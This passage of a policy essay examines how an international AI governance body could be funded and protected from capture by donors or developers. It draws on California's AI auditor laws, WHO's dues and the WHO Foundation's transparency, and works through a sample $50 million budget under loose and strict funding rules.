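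Developers who choose their regulator may look for a lenient one. The commission's threat to revoke a regulator's licence is meant to stop them, because a careful developer would not want to lose its protection from lawsuits through a careless developer's mistake. But the threat might be hard to carry out. If one regulator had certified the three largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and the commission might prefer to overlook the fault.

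Ball accepts that regulators would need staff from the industry, some of whom might own shares in the companies they check. He suggests making them sell the shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and limiting their proportion of the staff. One of his main sources is a paper co-written by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a company the scheme would cover. Common Dreams also lists Clark as a member of the ITU's AI commission, so he can help shape both the private and the intergovernmental option.

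The accountability problem is worse outside the United States. If certificates from American regulators became the accepted standard abroad, people in Kenya or Brazil would be subject to rules set by organisations that only an American commission could discipline. Governments made the same complaint about ICANN.

California is testing a weaker version. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws on AI auditing that the governor signed in September 2026. Audits remain voluntary. Auditors may apply for a state credential, and those who receive it must report each year on any funding that bears on their independence. From 2029, all auditors who check compliance with state AI law must register, and they may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same work at the company in the previous 12 months. An audit does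 not protect a company from lawsuits, but a court may take it into account.

One of the sponsors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to a separate Californian system while international standards were still developing. The laws have no track record yet, because the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for its credential.

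### Compulsory dues, pooled gifts and caps

Curl's basic rule is that an AI body should be able to do its core work without voluntary contributions, which requires compulsory dues. WHO's experience shows that dues keep decisions with the members as long as governments increase and pay them, but WHO's member governments did not reliably do either.

Curl suggests tying dues to what members gain. The International Maritime Organization charges members by the size of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade. An AI body might charge by computing capacity or AI revenue. This seems fair, but it would concentrate the dues on the United States and China, whose departure the body should fear most. If one country had 60% of the computing capacity and paid 60% of the dues, its exit would hurt the body far more than the American exit hurt WHO. Curl would cap each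 member's dues to stop members from gaming the formula, and this would also limit the damage from a departure. The UN already caps its largest payer's share of the regular budget at 22%.

He also wants penalties for non-payment and some flexibility for members in difficulty. CERN, the European physics laboratory, suspended Greece's fees during the country's debt crisis without expelling it. An AI body could withhold test results or computing time from a government that refused to pay. This might work better than WHO's rarely used power to suspend a member's vote.

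Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled gifts for the UN panel, so that nobody can match one government's money to one finding. WHO offers such a pool, but only about 7% of its voluntary funding in 2022–2023 came without even a broad theme attached. Donors who want control can avoid a pool unless the body refuses earmarked gifts.

Curl takes up a proposal by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas to require several donors for each project, cap each donor's share of a programme and list in advance the conditions donors may attach. A donor could, for example, reserve its money for vaccines but not require that they come from its own country.

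Curl gives no example of a body that has adopted the whole set, but WHO's polio programme shows how much a cap might reduce a budget. The Gates Foundation supplied 56.5% of the money in 2022 and 2023, so others gave $43.50 of every $100. If the foundation's share were capped at 25%, that $43.50 would have to make up at least three-quarters of the total. Unless others gave more, the programme could then spend at most $58 for every $100 it had before, a cut of 42%. A new AI body could adopt a cap more easily because it does not yet have a large programme that depends on one donor.

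### Fees, levies and endowments

Some bodies earn part of their income. The ITU received 20.9% of its 2024 budget from charges such as publication sales and filing fees for radio services. Curl proposes that an AI body charge developers for audits. If 45 companies paid $200,000 each, the body would collect $9 million a year, which he rounds to $10 million. Governments would have to make the audits compulsory, since a body that relied on voluntary customers would have an incentive to please them. A fee that companies owe regardless of the audit's result would reduce that incentive.

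A levy has a precedent in shipping. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, collect money from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea in member states. An AI levy could work the same way, with a charge on computing power. But the United States is not a member of the oil funds, and an AI levy without American companies would miss much of the industry.

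An endowment is money that a body invests so that the returns can fund its work. At a spending rate of 4% a year, a panel with an annual budget of $10 million would need an endowment of $250 million, half of what the foundations behind Humanity AI have promised to spend over five years. A donor who has already handed over the money cannot threaten to stop giving. Members could not use that threat either, so they would need another way to discipline the body, such as the power to replace its leaders.

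### A $50 million budget under two sets of rules

Suppose an AI body plans to spend $50 million a year. Its members want $18 million for testing models, $10 million for helping poorer governments, $8 million for an annual report, $6 million for tracking incidents, and $8 million for meetings and administration.

Under loose rules, the body accepts any gift, and its largest donor gives $18 million that can be spent only on testing. Under strict rules, dues supply most of the money and no donor may give more than 10% of the budget. The largest payer is then a state that owes $6.6 million in dues, 22% of the total, and adds $2.4 million to a pool.

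| $ million | Loose rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | 5 | 30 |
| Audit fees | 0 | 5 |
| Gifts without conditions | 5 | 10 |
| Earmarked gifts | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |
| Freely allocable | 10 (20%) | 45 (90%) |
| Largest payer's contribution | 18 | 9 |
| Total after it leaves | 32 | 41 |
| Freely allocable after it leaves | 10 | 36 |

Under the loose rules, if the other earmarks fit the plan, every programme gets what the members wanted until the largest donor leaves. Testing then loses all its money. The staff can still allocate $10 million freely, but $8 million of that must cover meetings and administration, which leaves at most $2 million for testing. Under the strict rules, members can keep the testing budget at $18 million by cutting $9 million from everything else.

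Removing the condition from the $18 million gift would have raised the share of funds the body could allocate freely from 20% to 56%. But if the donor left, the body would have $32 million, of which only $10 million would be free. A body therefore needs pooling to protect its members' choice of priorities, and dues and caps to protect it against a donor's departure.

Even the strict rules fail if the departing state is home to companies that pay $4 million of the audit fees. The body may then lose $13 million instead of $9 million, along with its legal right to test those companies' models. The other members could replace the money, but the testing team would have no access to the systems it most needed to examine.

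### WHO's rules on outsiders and the foundation beside it

Rules can also limit whom a body takes money from. Under the rules on non-state actors that WHO's members adopted in 2016, WHO does not deal with tobacco or arms companies. Its staff must assess the risks of working with other outsiders, and WHO lists its partners in a public register. A company generally may not fund a project if it has a direct commercial interest in the outcome. But the rules set no fixed limit on how much of a programme one foundation can fund, and the Gates Foundation was still paying for more than half of the polio work in 2022.

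The WHO Foundation, set up in 2020 as a separate legal entity, raises money for WHO, including from companies and rich individuals whom WHO cannot approach directly. Its founder promised to pass on the money "as flexibly and predictably as possible".

*Who funds the WHO Foundation?* (Maani, Adrion and Collin, 2025) examined every donation the foundation disclosed up to the end of 2023, a total of $82.8 million. It graded the foundation's openness from A to E, using the news organisation openDemocracy's scale for think tanks but raising the threshold for naming donors to $100,000.

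| Period | Donations ($ million) | From anonymous donors | Transparency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020–December 2021 | 28.2 | 33.9% | B |
| 2022 | 38.4 | 72.7% | D |
| 2023 | 16.1 | 87.1% | D |

The largest share, just under $40 million, went to the foundation's own operations. Maani and colleagues put this at about 56% of the money, but it is about 48% by their own totals. WHO took on a risk to its reputation for little money, since all $82.8 million would equal only about 1% of what it received for its 2020–2021 budget.

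The foundation's chief executive said that donors wanted anonymity because people would otherwise ask them for money or target them. WHO itself names its donors. The foundation's gift policy excludes only tobacco and firearms manufacturers by name, and does not mention makers of alcohol or sugary drinks. Meta, which critics blame for spreading health misinformation, paid for work in WHO's communications and digital health department. The data come from voluntary disclosures, not audited accounts, and do not show whether WHO or the donor proposed a project. But in a 2024 press release announcing corporate gifts, the foundation advertised its "unparalleled access to WHO".

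In *The WHO Foundation in global health governance*, Ralston, Wagner-Rizvi and colleagues found other gaps. The foundation named the chemical company INEOS as a partner in its 2021 annual report but did not include it in its list of donations. The researchers argue that moving these decisions outside WHO gave member states less chance to scrutinise them.

An AI body would find it hard to copy WHO's rule on commercial interests, because every frontier developer has an interest in the body's findings and the body still needs developers' cooperation. It could refuse their money but still require them to provide evidence. If governments set up a separate AI foundation, they could require it to publish every donor and the amount given, under the same rules as the body itself.

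### Access, staff and control of the agenda

An AI body would need a treaty or national laws to let its staff test systems before release, inspect records of serious incidents and publish what they find, because no funding rule can give it the right to examine a model. Guterres has noted a call for an institution that could "set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when AI reaches dangerous levels of capability, dpa-AFX reports. A September declaration led by Norway and Finland also pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body. Any such body would still depend on the few governments that can compel a frontier developer to give it access.

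California may offer a partial model. The governor has asked experts to study whether auditors should work on site at frontier companies, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. A legal requirement would be safer, since a company can withdraw its promise after an unwelcome report.

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) suggests linking the UN panel to the government institutes that already test models. The panel would then rely less on developers but more on the governments that own the institutes. Using test results from several countries would reduce that problem. An AI body could also have a power similar to WHO's power to act on unofficial reports of an outbreak. It could then follow up a warning from an employee or an outside researcher without waiting for the company to report it.

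A body also needs its own technical staff to judge what it receives. Curl doubts that an AI body could rely on volunteers, as the climate panel does, because it would have to report much more often. Staff and panel members should declare their interests and stay out of decisions that affect them. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues, who compare these and other approaches, recommend publication for the UN panel. Recusal should cover private interests but not the body's own mandate, to avoid repeating Gavi's practice of keeping WHO out of votes on WHO's work.

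Members need almost no money to control the meeting agenda. They can decide who may propose a topic, publish who proposed it and explain how they ranked the proposals. At the ITU's AI commission, by contrast, the company chief who co-chairs it announced what the first meeting would cover. The UN Dialogue's new chairs must consult governments on priorities before May 2027. If governments settle those priorities before they look for donors, researchers will be able to compare later spending with the priorities.
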